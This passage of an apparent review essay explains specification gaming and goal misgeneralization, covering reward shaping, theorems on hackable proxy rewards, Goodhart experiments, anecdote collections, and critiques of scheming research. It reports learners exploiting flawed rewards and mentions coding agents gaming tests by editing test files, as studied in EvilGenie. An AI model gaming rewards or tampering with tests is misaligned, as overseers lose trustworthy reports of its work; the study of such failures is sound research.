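Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the best policy (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions). They also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later described every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged.

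In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a tabular learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential already in its table. The designer's hint therefore affects what the agent tries early on, and experience can then correct it.

On the faulty-test view, potential-based shaping is a nearly ideal repair, because it adds no run-time overhead and is proven to leave the original reward's best policy unchanged. However, the proof guarantees only that. If the original reward already favours something the designer does not want, shaping preserves that as well.

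### A checkpoint example

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. It can step to the finish, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or to a checkpoint, which gives a reward of 3 each time the agent enters. From the checkpoint it can only step back to the junction, for no reward. The designer wants the agent to finish and added the checkpoint reward to encourage exploration.

An agent that loops forever receives 3 now, 3 again after two steps, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth

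$$3+0.9^2\times3+0.9^4\times3+\dots=\frac{3}{1-0.81}\approx15.8$$

This is more than 10, so the best policy never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loop is worth 3/(1 − 0.64), or about 8.3, so the best policy goes straight to the finish. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.84, where $3/(1-\gamma^2)=10$.

A fully trained Q-learning table would contain these values:

| Entry in the table | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.8 |
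|---|---|---|
| Junction: finish | 10 | 10 |
| Junction: enter the checkpoint | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| Checkpoint: step back | 14.2 | 8 |

The middle entry for a discount of 0.8 is 9.4 rather than 8.3 because the values are calculated for an agent that acts well afterwards. After one visit to the checkpoint, it would return and finish, for a total value of 3 + 0.64 × 10.

Early in training, the agent with a discount of 0.9 may seem well behaved. Suppose every entry starts at zero and each update corrects the whole error. The agent tries the finish, and that entry becomes 10. In the next episode it tries the checkpoint, and that entry becomes 3, so finishing still has a much higher value. The step back to the junction then gets a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the next visit, the checkpoint entry rises to 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1, and from then on looping is the agent's highest-valued move. A designer who stopped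 training after the first visit to the checkpoint would have an agent that finishes, but more training would make it loop.

Adding potential-based shaping on top of the bonus would leave looping as the best policy, so the designer has to replace the bonus with the shaping reward. Suppose the junction has a potential of 0 and the checkpoint a potential of 3/0.9, or about 3.33. With a discount of 0.9, entering the checkpoint still gives a reward of 3, but leaving it gives −3.33. The discounted reward for a lap is then 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0, and finishing is the best policy at either discount.

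The failure depends on the bonus and the discount, which the designer chose, and anyone who knows the layout can predict it before training starts. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The arithmetic of the junction is the same whatever kind of learner computes the values.

### When no policy can exploit a proxy

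The checkpoint bonus is one bad proxy among many possible ones. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe, and their answer is much stricter than one might expect. In their definition, two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Formally, if $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected rewards of a policy $\pi$ under the two functions, some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set satisfy

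$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. This can happen for uninteresting reasons, either because the functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or because one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

Their main theorem is that, on many sets of policies, an unhackable pair of reward functions must be equivalent unless at least one of them is trivial. It assumes finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The set of policies must also contain an open subset, which roughly means a group of policies whose action probabilities can all vary slightly in any direction.

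The proof depends on describing a policy by its visit counts. The count $\mathcal F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected reward is then a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mathcal R(s,a)\,\mathcal F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines the direction in that space in which total reward increases fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in policy increases total reward under one and decreases it under the other.

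Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each unit of $x$ and 2 for each unit of $y$, while the true reward gives 1 and 2.1. A step that adds 2.05 to $x$ and takes 1 from $y$ raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. Even this small loss makes the pair hackable, because the definition sets no minimum size for the loss.

Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even when only good policies are considered, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum also contains an open subset. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one action with a probability at or above a chosen threshold below 1.

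### The exception for finite sets

The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot cannot partly clean a room. Whenever one set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another, it contains at least one more rewarded room. The other set can make up for that only by including the kitchen, which adds just 1, so the owner is at worst indifferent between the two.

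A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

The safe proxy also fails when policies can be randomised. A robot that cleans the attic half the time gets 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, which is how the impossibility theorem applies once probabilities can vary freely.

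Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts, and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. They construct the proxy by gradually rotating the true reward vector and stopping when some pair of policies becomes tied, just before their order would reverse. For example, a reward that ranks policy A above B and B above C might become one that ties B and C below A.

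*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs another condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The smallest counterexample is a set of two policies that the true reward ranks differently. Any non-trivial proxy must also rank them differently, so it either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it. The correction is minor because the visit counts in most sets of policies do not all lie on one line.

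The exception applies to an agent that always takes the highest-valued move in its table, because such an agent can have only finitely many policies. The number can still be large. A grid of 25 squares with four moves allows 4²⁵ policies, or about a million billion. Some safe simplification of the reward exists for such an agent, but the theorem does not guarantee that it resembles anything a designer would write. Even small changes to the room values can make a simplification unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot's owner can safely give a reward of 1 for each. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms combined, and the equal reward becomes hackable.

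The theorem supports the optimisation view's claim that an inexact score nearly always ranks some policies wrongly. But the view also depends on the errors being large and within reach of the search, neither of which the theorem establishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some elaborate policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

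### How often more optimisation makes things worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy reduces the true reward in four kinds of small decision problem. In grid worlds, an agent moved around a square grid with sides of 2 to 14 cells. In cliff worlds, it also risked slipping over an edge next to its path. In tree worlds, it chose between branches. Random worlds had 2 to 512 states and transition probabilities drawn at random.

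Each problem had two randomly drawn reward functions, one of which was treated as the true reward. Mixing the two in different proportions produced ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it. Each problem was solved by value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of values using the exact rules of the environment. The agents therefore used no neural network, had no simulator bugs to exploit and did not depend on lucky exploration.

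To vary the optimisation pressure, Karwowski and colleagues used two methods. One added a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward, with weight $\alpha$, and found the best policy for the combined reward. The other computed the best values $Q^\star$ for the proxy and then chose actions with probabilities

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha}$$

In both methods, a large $\alpha$ gives nearly random behaviour, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the agent does whatever the proxy ranks highest. If the true reward rises and then falls as $\alpha$ shrinks, the proxy shows the pattern that Goodhart's law predicts.

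This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues call it common but not universal. They found it less severe for short-sighted agents. This fits the checkpoint example, where lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 removed the loop.

The figure depends on how the problems and proxies were sampled. Random proxies are probably poor models of the ones designers write, because a designer tries to capture the goal but may make the same mistake in many related states. The rate for hand-written rewards could be higher or lower.

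### Why the true reward turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with the same geometry of visit counts. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Optimization starts from a random policy inside the solid. The quickest way to increase the proxy is to move along its arrow, and this also increases the true reward if the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away. Eventually the path hits a side and has to turn. It then follows the side in a direction that still increases the proxy, but that direction may lower the true reward.

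Suppose the solid is a flat rectangle in which $x$ runs from −3 to 3 and $y$ from −1 to 1, and the agent starts at the centre. The proxy is $x+2y$ and the true reward is $-x+2y$, so their arrows are about 53 degrees apart. The agent moves along the proxy's arrow to (0.5, 1) on the top edge, then slides right along that edge to the corner (3, 1).

| Point on the path | Proxy | True reward $-x+2y$ | A different true reward, $0.5x+2y$ |
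|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top edge (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Corner (3, 1) | 5 | −1 | 3.5 |

The true reward in the last column points only about 12 degrees away from the proxy, and it rises all the way. The true reward can fall along a side only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that side. Here the second angle is about 27 degrees. This explains why many proxies in the experiments caused no fall.

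It also explains why stronger optimisation is riskier. Each time the path meets a new side, proxy reward rises more slowly along it, because the side is closer to a right angle with the proxy's arrow. A smaller difference between the proxy and the true reward is then enough to make the true reward fall. This mechanism does not require noise in the score, so it differs from the luck that inflated the winning score among 1,000 candidates.

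The explanation assumes that the agent follows the steepest path. Karwowski and colleagues expect most optimisation algorithms to roughly follow it, because they resemble gradient methods. An evolutionary algorithm that jumps between distant policies may not follow it, but would still end up in the bad corner if it found the proxy's best policy.

### Stopping early, and the price

The geometry suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Let $p$ be the proxy's arrow within the solid, with length $\lVert p\rVert$. The agent stops before the first step for which

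$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\mathcal F^{\pi_{i+1}}-\mathcal F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\lVert p\rVert\sin\theta$$

The left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance through the space of visit counts. While it stays above the threshold, the step is aligned closely enough with the proxy that no true reward within angle $\theta$ can fall. Below the threshold, at least one of the possible true rewards would fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking along the path, as it does on the steepest path, stopping at the threshold maximizes the worst-case true reward.

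In the rectangle, the proxy's arrow is √5, or about 2.24, long. With $\theta$ at 53 degrees, the threshold is about 1.79. The agent gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the top edge but only 1 per unit along it, which is below the threshold. It therefore stops when it reaches the edge, where the true reward $-x+2y$ peaks at 1.5.

But if the true reward is $0.5x+2y$ and the designer, unsure of this, still allows for 53 degrees, the agent stops at the same point and gets 2.25, when continuing would have given it 3.5. Stopping early also does not take the agent to the best policy for the true reward, which for $-x+2y$ is at the opposite end of the top edge and is worth 5.

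In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. The table gives the share of true reward lost by using the rule when Karwowski and colleagues varied pressure in the second way. The first way gave similar results.

| Problem | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree worlds | 21% | 9% |
| Grid worlds, random rewards | 31% | 22% |
| Grid worlds with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
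| Cliff worlds | 44% | 42% |

These are large losses to accept to avoid a fall that occurred in fewer than a fifth of cases, so the rule makes most sense where a fall would do serious harm. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on $\theta$, because the guarantee no longer holds if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer believes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements of the true reward, which assumes that experts can recognise good behaviour.

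### Wrong models and looser definitions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. It similarly defines a world model (a learned or hand-built account of how actions change the state) as exploitable if the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders under the same reward. Sims's simulator was exploitable in this sense if it ranked twitching creatures above ordinary swimmers that would have beaten them in real water.

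On any set of policies that contains an open subset, such a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. The proof needed different methods, because expected reward is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way.

Even under the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward on a finite set of policies, there may be no imperfect model that is safe in the corresponding sense. The paper instead defines a looser standard with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and derives a planning horizon within which a model is guaranteed to meet it. The faulty-test view's distinction between a bad score and a bad simulator therefore matters less, since either can reverse the order of two policies and careful work can rarely eliminate every reversal.

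*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition of hackability, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the way a system behaves now. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Under this definition, a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change doesn't count as reward hacking, because nobody expected the robot to solve it.

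The checkpoint example fails even this weaker test. Suppose the true reward is 10 for finishing and 0 for everything else, and the reference policy chooses at random at the junction. On average, it finishes once, enters the checkpoint once and steps back once. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward over those steps is about 0.96, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour would have found it almost perfect. Yet with a discount of 0.9, the policy that maximises the proxy never finishes, so it earns no true reward, while the random policy always finishes eventually.

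### What the reward alone can explain

The tabular cases are strong evidence that specification gaming does not need an opaque network. They also show that repairing the simulator is not always enough, because the environment in the checkpoint example works exactly as its designer intended. A proponent of the faulty-test view can still fairly blame the reward in both the bicycle and checkpoint examples, since the bicycle's reward now has a standard repair and the flaw in the checkpoint's reward can be found with one line of arithmetic.

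The reply is less convincing for larger problems. To calculate the flaw in advance, a designer needs a complete list of states and transitions. To recognise it as a flaw, the designer must also know clearly which outcomes are unwanted. Karwowski and colleagues could measure every fall in the true reward only because they had generated that reward themselves.

Whether a proxy fails under optimisation pressure depends on its angle to the true goal and on the shape of the environment, as well as on how hard the agent optimises. With a discount factor of 0.8, perfect optimisation of the flawed checkpoint reward produces exactly the behaviour the designer wanted. In about four-fifths of the sampled cases, maximising an imperfect proxy caused no fall in true reward.

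## How much can a collection of anecdotes prove?

Karwowski and colleagues could calculate how often their proxies failed because they generated every problem themselves, and the re-examination of GenProg's repairs started from a fixed list of defects. For the falling towers, the thick lens and the radio, there is no total number of experiments from which to calculate a failure rate. A supporter of the faulty-test view can object that these are memorable exceptions, picked from decades of experiments that mostly went as planned.

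### How the two main collections came about

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. They call it a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand.

First-hand accounts matter because the stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth, but they can still be wrong. Feldt is an author of both versions of the aircraft-brake story, and the two differ on what went wrong in the simulator. Co-authorship also gave people a reason to send in a good story, and the organisers wanted to convince biologists that digital evolution is as creative as natural evolution.

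The collection is about surprising results, only some of which are specification gaming. The article groups its anecdotes under 27 headings, of which 11 concern misspecified fitness functions or bugs. The others describe legitimate solutions that nobody expected, or parallels with biology. In one of the unexpected solutions, Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. His team suspected an exploit, but tested the solution on every possible case and found that it was correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

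Victoria Krakovna's public list, introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), has a narrower scope. She merged several existing lists and invited submissions through an online form. She includes only behaviours she judges to be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By 2020 the list had about 60 examples. Krakovna and colleagues describe such behaviour as common but give no rate. The list also draws on Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, so a case in both collections is still one piece of evidence.

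### Biases in both directions

Collections of anecdotes tend to leave out fitness functions that worked the first time, because the researchers have no failure to report. Striking failures, on the other hand, get submitted and retold. *Specification gaming examples in AI* reported a number of new submissions after Krakovna's list attracted attention. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) still uses three of the cases that Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020: the boat that circled for power-ups, the simulated walker that slid along the ground, and a claw that fooled a human judge by hovering in front of a ball.

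Most failures probably never reach print. Lehman explains that researchers tend to see a gamed fitness function as their own mistake and fix it before running the experiment they publish. Lehman and colleagues add that many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report, and that the surprising result is often unrelated to the research question. Journals also expect an article to present the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others.

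The published record may also underrepresent the tasks on which a simple substitute score would do worst. According to Lehman, researchers are unlikely to pursue or publish experiments in which such a score fails. And work on evolved robots tends to use simulated worlds that contain only what the task needs, so a robot often has nothing valuable to break.

Neither collection can include gaming that nobody noticed. GenProg's wrong repairs passed as successes for three years, until other researchers reran the tests.

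A simple formula shows why a count of anecdotes cannot settle the matter. Let $N$ be the number of experiments that a field has run, $p$ the share in which the learner gamed its score, and $r$ the share of those cases that end up in a collection. The number of cases collected is then

$$C=N\,p\,r$$

Readers see only $C$, the number of entries in the collection. Suppose researchers have run 100,000 experiments. The collection would have 30 entries if 1% of the experiments involved gaming ($p$) and 3% of those cases reached the collection ($r$), or if $p$ were 50% and $r$ were 0.06%. Lehman's reasons for thinking that $r$ is small make a higher $p$ more plausible, but nobody has measured $r$.

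### What a collection can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Ofria's organisms show that gaming does not require a neural network, and Layzell's circuits show that it does not require a simulator. The cases also come from different teams, decades and types of software, so it is hard to blame them on one laboratory's habits or one faulty package.

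The same variety gives no evidence about which learners game their scores most. If a collection has forty anecdotes about evolved creatures and ten about evolved circuits, the most likely reason is that more people evolve creatures.

Krakovna has used her list to answer people who say of each example that the designer could just close the loophole. She argues that fifty loopholes do not look obvious in hindsight, even though any one of them does. This is a fair reply to the claim that a careful designer would foresee them all. It is a weaker reply to the claim that patching works, because fifty loopholes from fifty projects could mean that each project needed only one patch. Krčah's second exploit and the physicists' second failure are better evidence that patching can fail, since each followed a repair.

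Lehman and colleagues claim that the most common surprise in their field is a gap between intended and actual selection. They base this on the experience of a large group of specialists and the stories they received, not on a count. They suggest surveying practitioners in future work, but note that this would still depend on self-reports.

Even if the claim is true, it concerns only the share of surprises. If 20 experiments in 1,000 surprise their designers and 12 of those involve such a gap, the gap occurs in 60% of the surprises but only 1.2% of the experiments.

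Lehman's remark that nearly every practitioner has met the problem has a similar limit. Suppose each experiment independently has a 2% chance of producing an exploit. A researcher who runs 200 experiments has a chance of

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$$

of seeing at least one. Almost everyone in the field would have a story, although 98% of experiments had gone well.

### The comparison with ape language

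*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the use of anecdotes in a neighbouring field, which studies claims that language models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but her observers recorded such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance.

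The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also raised the possibility that chimpanzees had simply learned that making lots of signs brought food or tickles sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats four mistakes from ape-language research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and unwarranted mental language. They do not direct this criticism at specification gaming, and they cite the literature on it as one reason to take scheming seriously. They also compare Nim's signing to reward hacking. In the ape studies, gaming was the mundane alternative to the claim that the apes had learned language.

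Their point about anecdotes applies to any claim about how common gaming is, but less to claims that a particular exploit was real. In their example, a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which. An evolved exploit has usually shown such a pattern already, because a design that spreads through a population has scored well generation after generation. A fresh run may not find the same exploit, though. Krčah's static towers, for example, appeared only occasionally.

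The demand for controls applies fully to these anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues object to studies that treat perfect behaviour as the baseline, since any noisy system will sometimes fall short of it. Likewise, an evolved robot can behave badly under a good fitness function, so a bad result alone does not show that the function was at fault. The best substitute for a control here is often the effect of fixing the score. When Sims let the creatures settle before measuring their speed, the towers lost their advantage, which is good evidence that the original score had favoured them.

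One of their criticisms is that in many scheming studies, the researchers write a scenario that steers a language model towards the harmful act, so the model may only be following hints. This hardly applies here, because a genetic algorithm does not read instructions and the experimenters were usually trying to get a different behaviour.

### "Cheating" and "playing dead"

The literature on evolution often uses words for mental states. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve the word "deception" for cases where an agent misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. None of the cases below comes near that standard, and each can be described without mental language.

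| Phrase used by Lehman and colleagues | What happened | What the phrase wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms were "playing dead" | They stopped replicating when they received the test inputs | They sensed a threat and hid from it |
| Krčah's creatures found a "cheat" | Their score rose although they did not jump | They knew a rule and broke it |
| Evolution has its own "agenda" | Programs padded with useless code suffered less from mutation, so they spread | Something wanted a different outcome |

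A wrong picture of a system can lead to wrong predictions. Ofria's organisms could change only through mutation and selection, and his final repair removed the advantage of replicating faster. Someone who pictured them as hiding from a predator they understood might have expected them to look for a way around his next safeguard.

But the case against mental language weakens claims about specification gaming much less than claims about scheming. Whether a model is scheming or just following an instruction depends on what it is trying to do, so a claim of scheming fails if the mental description is unjustified. The definition of specification gaming compares a score with what the designer wanted, so only the designer's intentions matter. Each middle entry in the table still describes a high score, or a passed test, that failed to serve its purpose. The criticism applies more to the term "goal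 misgeneralization", because the word "goal" attributes an aim to the learner.

### The missing experiment

A better test would give several kinds of learner the same tasks, the same flawed scores and the same amount of search, and would report every run. No published study seems to have done this. Lehman left open whether evolutionary methods have safety problems of their own, and a collection of mishaps from unrelated projects cannot settle that question.

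The learners would have to differ in one respect at a time. For example, a genetic algorithm and Q-learning could each fill in the same table of moves, and a genetic algorithm and a gradient method could each train the same small network. Comparing the two methods within either pair would isolate the effect of the search. Comparing the genetic algorithm's table with its network would show whether the form of the result matters. Genetic programming could produce human-readable programs for the same tasks.

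Each task would need a flawed score and a corrected one, with every learner trained on both. The corrected score is the control. If a learner behaves badly just as often with it, the flaw is not the cause. To be fair to the faulty-test view, the flawed scores should be honest first drafts by competent engineers, frozen before anyone sees a result. If the bugs were planted deliberately, the experiment would show only that learners can find planted bugs.

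A fair comparison between types of learner requires equal search effort, because a larger search is more likely to hit a rare exploit. If one random candidate in 1,000 triggers the exploit, a learner that tries 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding it, and one that tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. This difference comes entirely from the number of candidates tried, so it isn't evidence that the second type of learner is more prone to gaming.

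Even then, effort has no single measure. Q-learning updates its table after every move, whereas a genetic algorithm may use only the final score of each run, so the number of simulated moves is probably a fairer basis for comparison than the number of candidates. The researchers could also report results at several levels of effort. They should not assume that stronger learners will game more often, because MIRI describes the evidence on whether more capable AI models do so as mixed.

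Someone must also decide which runs count as gaming, preferably by a rule written in advance and without knowing which learner produced the result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) offers a partial model. It gives coding agents easy opportunities to game programming tests and compares three detection methods against human review: held-out tests, language-model judges, and a check for edits to the test files. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be a hidden measure of the intended gait, plus human review of the recordings.

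The number of runs matters as well. If a learner games its score in none of 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 80 runs of each learner to distinguish reliably between rates of 20% and 40%, which is feasible for small simulated tasks. Registering the plan beforehand, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend for research on scheming, would make it harder to leave out uninteresting runs.

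Similar rates of gaming across learners at equal effort would support the optimisation view. It would support the faulty-test view if engineers' first drafts rarely led to gaming, and the strong opacity view if networks went wrong much more often than tables trained by the same method. The rates would apply only to the chosen tasks. To estimate how often gaming happens in ordinary research, laboratories would have to log each new fitness function before its first run and record the result, including failures they now fix without recording.

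## Can a learner without a neural network acquire the wrong goal?

Nearly all the cases so far are specification gaming. Researchers can detect goal misgeneralization only by testing a trained learner in new conditions, and those who evolve programs or train tabular learners have rarely done that. A readable learner that went competently to the wrong place would count against both the strong opacity view and the faulty-test view's claim that simple learners have no goals.

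### A corridor with ten cells

Such a learner is easy to construct on paper. Ten cells lie in a row, numbered from left to right, with a coin in cell 10 throughout training. The learner starts each episode in a random cell from 1 to 9 and can step left or right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. After training, the designer moves the coin to cell 2 and starts the learner in cell 5.

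A position-only table stores one value for each combination of the learner's cell and a move, for 20 entries in total. Q-learning gives "right" in cell 5 a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the reward arrives on the fifth step. "Left" gets 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, because the detour adds two steps. "Right" has the higher value in every cell from 1 to 9. With the coin in cell 2, the learner therefore walks from cell 5 to the right-hand end, away from the coin. It did nothing unwanted in training and still reaches the end from any cell, so by the usual test this is goal misgeneralization.

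A position-and-coin table also includes the coin's cell, so it has 200 entries. Training updates only 18 of them, those for a coin in cell 10 and a learner to its left. The rest keep their starting value of zero. When the coin is in cell 2, both moves therefore have the same value, and the learner's behaviour depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software chooses at random, the learner wanders, which is a capability failure. If it takes the first move on its list and that move is "right", the learner goes to the right-hand end. An observer would record a wrong goal, although the table contains no information about what to do when the coin is in cell 2. If "left" came first on the list, the same table would send the learner straight to the coin.

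The designer could also record only whether the coin is to the learner's left or right. That table has four entries, and training fills only the two for a coin on the right. The learner then goes to any coin on its right, wherever it starts, but behaves arbitrarily when the coin is on its left.

A table carries nothing over from one row to another, so it generalises only where its designer has put several situations in the same row. Its inductive bias is therefore the designer's choice of what to record. The position-only table puts all coin positions in one row, so what it learns with the coin in cell 10 also applies when the coin is elsewhere.

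### The shortest program that works

Program search gives a cleaner example. Suppose we build programs from four symbols: "left", "right", a test of whether the coin is to the left, and a test of whether there is a wall to the right. Each test has two branches, one for yes and one for no. The one-symbol program "right" gets a perfect score in training. So does a three-symbol program that steps left if the coin is to the left and steps right otherwise.

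A search that prefers the shorter of two equally good programs returns "right". A search without that rule will probably still find "right" first. If the search builds programs by drawing symbols at random with equal odds, it produces "right" with probability 1/4 and the three-symbol program with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64, so the program with the wrong goal is 16 times as likely.

Unlike the position-only table, this search had access to the coin's position. It still returned a program that ignored the coin, because that program was simpler and scored just as well in training. The program contains no network, anyone can read it, and the search used no gradient. This example refutes the claim that goal misgeneralization requires a neural network, but it doesn't show how often real program searches behave this way.

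If the designer varies the training levels by putting the coin to the left in some of them, the program "right" fails on those levels and the three-symbol program scores higher. The position-only table gets no similar benefit, because it cannot distinguish one coin position from another.

### Does a learner that cannot detect the coin have a goal?

One could object that the position-only table has no goal at all. Its input doesn't represent the coin, so it never chooses the right-hand end over the coin.

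The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use does not settle this. It compares how well a path is explained by an agent with some goal and by a device with fixed responses. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they had constructed by rule, so the test involved no learning. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 when it led from a random start to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The position-only table produces the first kind of path.

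In the corridor, however, whether an agent or a device better explains the walk depends on which devices are considered. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of the ten cells as its goal and walks straight there. The five-step walk from cell 5 to cell 10 then has a probability of 1/10. The devices in the grid test responded only to the kind of square in front of them. Half of such devices would step right whenever the next cell is empty, so the walk has a probability of 1/2 and a device is the better explanation. If each device instead stores a separate move for every cell, five cells must all contain "right", so the probability falls to 1/32 and an agent is the better explanation.

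Changing the environment is more informative than arguing about the word "goal". If the designer extends the corridor to 15 cells, the program "right" continues to cell 15. The position-only table has no trained entries beyond cell 9, so its learner will probably stay around cell 10. The two learners looked identical in the original corridor because the program's fixed direction led to the same place the table had learned to reach. Saying they have different goals is useful to the extent that it predicts such differences.

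The objection still has some force when a learner lacks the input it needs, because a supporter of the faulty-test view can blame whoever chose the inputs. That reply does not work for the program search, although they could still blame the designer for never moving the coin.

### CoinRun and its explanation

The CoinRun agent's input included the coin, unlike the position-only table's. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

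To test what the agent had learned instead of "go to the coin", the researchers made the wall at the right-hand end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". Training also produced a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chose moves.

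A learner that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In the corridor, if the designer puts the learner and the coin in different random cells, always moving right collects the coin exactly half the time. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline for CoinRun by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than the baseline predicted, even when the coin had never been moved during training. The agent seems to have responded to the coin a little, which the position-only table cannot do.

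*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failure to underspecified training and inductive bias. According to the paper, an agent is likely to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. In one of the paper's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

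This explanation fits the corridor program exactly and doesn't depend on neural networks. A designer can predict the program's bias by counting symbols and seeing that "right" is the simpler program, but people usually discover a large network's biases only through experiments. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed the colour rather than the shape, a preference nobody could have predicted from the reward.

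### Evolved programs on new trails

The closest real counterpart to the corridor is an experiment with digital organisms. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved these organisms in a system called Avida. Each organism had its own grid with a trail of food. It could sense only whether the cell it occupied held food, a signal to turn left or right, or nothing, so it could not detect the end of the trail without stepping off.

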